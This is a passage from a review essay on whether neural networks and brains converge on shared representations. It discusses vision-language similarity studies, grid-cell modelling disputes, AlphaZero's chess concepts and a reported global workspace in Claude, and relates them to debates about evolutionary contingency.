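Longer captions did not close the gap. Koepke and colleagues used another AI system to help write captions of up to 500 words, but the similarity stopped improving at 100 to 250 words. They conclude that vision and language networks share broad categories but organize the details differently. They compare this to the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's idea that each species lives in its own perceptual world. That idea is also close to Rescher's view of alien science.

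It is also unclear whether better networks will become more alike. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language networks, including recent ones, and found that the newer networks were no longer becoming more similar to the vision network as they improved on tests of reasoning and knowledge. This is a reason to doubt convergence but does not refute it, because the trend toward similarity partly continued on two older language tests, and the researchers did not improve the vision and language networks together.

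*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming", but adds that there is no consensus on what networks are converging towards. There is strong evidence that networks have more neighbours in common than chance would produce, but much weaker evidence that they converge on a single shared representation.

### Equal performance with different insides

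Two networks can produce the same outputs but differ inside. For example, if one layer doubles a number and the next halves it, the output is the same as if neither had changed it. Shi and colleagues trained pairs of simple networks to compress data and then reconstruct it, starting each network from different random weights. They then checked whether the two networks in each pair represented the data with matching neighbours and distances. None of the 48 pairs matched at any amount of data. When the researchers added a small penalty for large weights, the pairs matched reliably once they had about 4,000 examples.

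A minor change in the training method erased the effect of the random start, but more data did not. Without the penalty, the networks still came to keep the same main directions of variation in the data, but they stretched each one by different amounts. The researchers expected larger image networks trained without the penalty to differ in their neighbours too, but with enough images all 96 pairs matched, so the simple case may exaggerate the problem.

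Networks can also differ in how they calculate. In 2023 Ziqian Zhong and colleagues examined small networks that had learned to add numbers as on a clock face, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. Some networks added the angles of the two numbers, while others used a method based on the point halfway between them. Modest changes in architecture affected which method a network learned. The networks reached the same answers by different methods even in arithmetic, where Minsky had the best reason to expect identical ideas.

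Koepke and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Akarsh Kumar and co-authors that compared two kinds of optimizer. Visitors to a website had bred small picture-drawing networks by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked. Kumar's group used the standard method to train other networks of the same design to draw the same pictures. In the bred network for a skull, changing a single weight could open or close the mouth, whereas similar changes in the trained network mostly distorted the picture. The two networks drew the same picture but had very different internal organization, as Gould's followers would predict. However, the study covers only one kind of task, and a network that draws a single picture isn't under the pressure from many tasks that Huh and colleagues consider important.

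### Networks and brains

Some similarities between networks and brains are well established. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field trained a simple program to describe patches of natural photographs using as few active elements as possible. Its elements became detectors for edges at particular angles, much like cells in the part of a mammal's cortex that first receives visual signals. The early layers of many vision networks contain similar detectors. This is a good case of convergence because the program learned without labels and inherited no brain structure, and edges are common wherever there are solid objects and light.

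Evidence about later stages of vision is harder to interpret. In 2014 Daniel Yamins and colleagues found that networks better at recognizing objects were also better at predicting the activity of neurons in a monkey's visual cortex. For such comparisons, researchers show the same pictures to the network and the animal, then look for a weighted combination of the network's units that predicts each neuron. With thousands of units to combine, they can sometimes get a good fit even when the network and the brain are not very similar. Gröger and colleagues note that the choice of measure can also change which networks look most like a brain.

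Huh and colleagues take networks' resemblance to brains as further support for their hypothesis. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) proposes a more direct test. If networks and brains are both approaching one representation of reality, whatever makes networks more alike, such as greater size, should also make them more like brains.

According to global workspace theory, the human brain does most of its work unconsciously, but a small part of its information becomes available to many processes at once. People can report that information and reason with it. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) claim to have found something similar in Claude, the language model built by their company, Anthropic.

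Researchers used a tool called the Jacobian lens to estimate how much each pattern of activity inside a language model affects the words it will eventually produce, averaged over many contexts. This picks out the concepts the model is ready to put into words, which the researchers call the J-space. MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) reports that the J-space has all five properties they looked for. The model can report the J-space's contents and use them in deliberate reasoning, while most of its processing is automatic. Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop global workspace theory, locate the J-space in a band of the model's middle layers in their commentary *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026).

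If the finding holds up, a division between a small shared store and a large amount of automatic processing may be useful to any system that handles many tasks. But the similarity is in what the parts do. The brain theory relies on distant groups of neurons that keep one another active through loops, whereas a language model passes information through its layers in one direction for each word. Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* also acknowledges that the brain theory inspired much of the work. Researchers who look for a structure they already know from the brain are more likely to find it than one that no brain has. Claude also learned from text by people, who often write about what they are thinking and why.

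### The dispute over grid cells

When a rat explores an open floor, some cells in its brain each fire at many points that form a regular triangular grid. *Accurate path integration in continuous attractor network models of grid cells* (2008) explains why researchers connect these grid cells with path integration, the running total of movements that desert ants also use to get home. If networks that learn path integration also develop grid cells, then perhaps any good navigator would develop them.

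Early results seemed to support this. In 2018 Cueva and Wei reported gridlike activity in networks trained to track their position (*Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks*). The same year Andrea Banino and colleagues at DeepMind reported grid cells in a larger network that could also navigate to a goal. Ben Sorscher, Surya Ganguli and colleagues then obtained clear triangular grids and offered a mathematical theory of why they form.

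*If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (2026), a review of this research, describes problems with the early results. Cueva and Wei's grids were often square. Sorscher and colleagues doubted DeepMind's grids, which may have been no more gridlike than smoothed random noise. Real grid cells are organized into separate modules, and a third group's network had such modules only because the group had built them in.

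The main criticism came in 2022 from *No free lunch from deep learning in neuroscience*, by Rylan Schaeffer, Mikail Khona and Ila Fiete. They trained thousands of networks with different settings. Most learned to keep track of their position, but few developed grid cells. Whether grid cells appeared depended heavily on what the network was trained to predict. Sorscher's networks predicted the activity of simulated place cells, each of which was active at one location and suppressed in a ring around it. Without the ring, grid cells usually failed to appear. Schaeffer and colleagues argued that the modellers already knew the brain contains grid cells and had chosen settings that produce them.

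Sorscher and colleagues replied that their theory had predicted from the start which targets should produce grids. They argued that the critics' own simulations showed triangular grids in exactly the cases the theory predicts. They set out the full theory in the journal *Neuron* in 2023. Fiete's group then compared two of the theory's assumptions about place cells with recordings from animals and concluded that neither was likely to be true of real brains. The group also trained networks on a different set of objectives, without place-cell targets, and obtained grid cells in several modules.

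Both sides accept that learning to navigate produces grids only under certain conditions, but they disagree about whether those conditions are natural. The 2026 review is fairly optimistic. It explains that the demand for an efficient code can produce triangular grids by itself, while the demand for path integration lines up their axes, and it finds strong support for the idea that the two together are sufficient. Li, Deng and Wang (2020), in *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks*, also obtained grid cells "under a proper setting of training parameters", and found gridlike activity in networks doing tasks unrelated to space. This suggests that grids are more common, but less closely tied to navigation, than they had seemed.

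The critics' networks are the most useful evidence here because they include failures to converge, which lists of convergent cases leave out. Most of them navigated without grid cells, so navigation does not require them. Grid cells may be a good solution for a navigator that also has to store positions efficiently. Even a network that has grid cells may not depend on them. *The Principle of Isomorphism* (2025) cites research by Mikkel Lepperød and colleagues, who found that other cells did the path integration in their simulated agents.

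### Human data as a shared inheritance

Most language networks have learned from much of the same internet text, just as crows and apes both inherited nerve cells. That text already divides the world into cats, buses and horses, so two networks trained on it may have similar categories because both learned them from the same people. If so, the networks would not be independent cases in Powell and Mariscal's terms. Koepke and colleagues say we would expect overlapping internet data to produce the broad categories that vision and language networks share.

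Some results suggest that human language increases similarity. Huh and colleagues found that vision networks trained with captions resembled language networks more than other vision networks did. But a study by You and colleagues found that vision networks trained on images with no text or labels also had more neighbours in common with language networks than chance would produce. This is better evidence of independence, but it isn't ideal because people took the photographs. They point cameras at faces, dogs and buildings, and usually put the subject in the middle.

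DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess in 2017 from the rules alone, by playing against itself. In 2022 Thomas McGrath and colleagues reported that they could read many human chess concepts, such as which side has the stronger pieces and whether a king is in danger, from the activity of its network. Since AlphaZero trained without human games, these concepts can't have come from human players. Lisa Schut and colleagues later extracted concepts from AlphaZero that were missing from human games. After studying AlphaZero's moves, four grandmasters got better at solving positions based on those concepts.

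The concepts AlphaZero shares with human players support the view that a problem can determine part of its solution. But chess has a small board and exact rules, and both were trying to win the same game. A mind in the physical world has much more choice about what to pay attention to. Finding a concept in a network's activity also does not show that the network uses it.

Researchers have done much less work on systems that learn by acting in a simulated world. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) describes the hypothesis as largely unexplored for networks that predict the results of actions. Huh and colleagues also acknowledge a bias in how networks are developed, because engineers often try to imitate human reasoning and prefer designs that suit existing chips. Networks could therefore become more humanlike even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

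### Which levels, and whose view

The evidence differs greatly between the levels at which two minds could be alike.

| Level | Similarity found | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|
| Abilities | Many designs learn the same tasks | Engineers chose the tasks and kept the designs that worked |
| Computations | Edge detection recurs in networks and brains | Networks add and navigate in more than one way |
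| Representations | Networks share broad categories and some neighbours | They share distances and fine detail much less, and human data may explain part of the likeness |
| Architecture | One language model may have a workspace like the brain's | The brain theory guided the search |
| Physical parts | None, since chips are not nerve cells | |

This pattern fits Gould's view of broad channels with contingent details better than Conway Morris's expectation that minds elsewhere would be very similar to ours. Edge detectors and AlphaZero's chess concepts do support Conway Morris, because neither came from human examples. Both arise where the problem is well defined, like his best cases, such as carbonic anhydrase. His view would gain more support if networks kept becoming more alike in detail as they took on more tasks, but results from 2026 are mixed on whether this is happening.

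The networks give more support to Beatty's sense of contingency in which outcomes depend on earlier conditions than to the one in which the same starting point can lead to different outcomes. Copies of the same language network, trained from different random weights, remained similar even in fine detail. Networks trained on pictures and networks trained on text were not similar at that level of detail. At least in large networks, random differences between training runs seem to matter less than the network's design and training data. A replay of evolution from the same starting point might therefore produce a similar mind, while a lineage with different sensory abilities could produce a rather different one.

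None of this helps estimate how likely intelligence is to evolve, because engineers rewarded these abilities directly. The comparison is also narrower than the variety of networks suggests. Nearly all of them learned through small corrections to their weights, a method natural selection doesn't use, and most of the large ones have closely related architectures.
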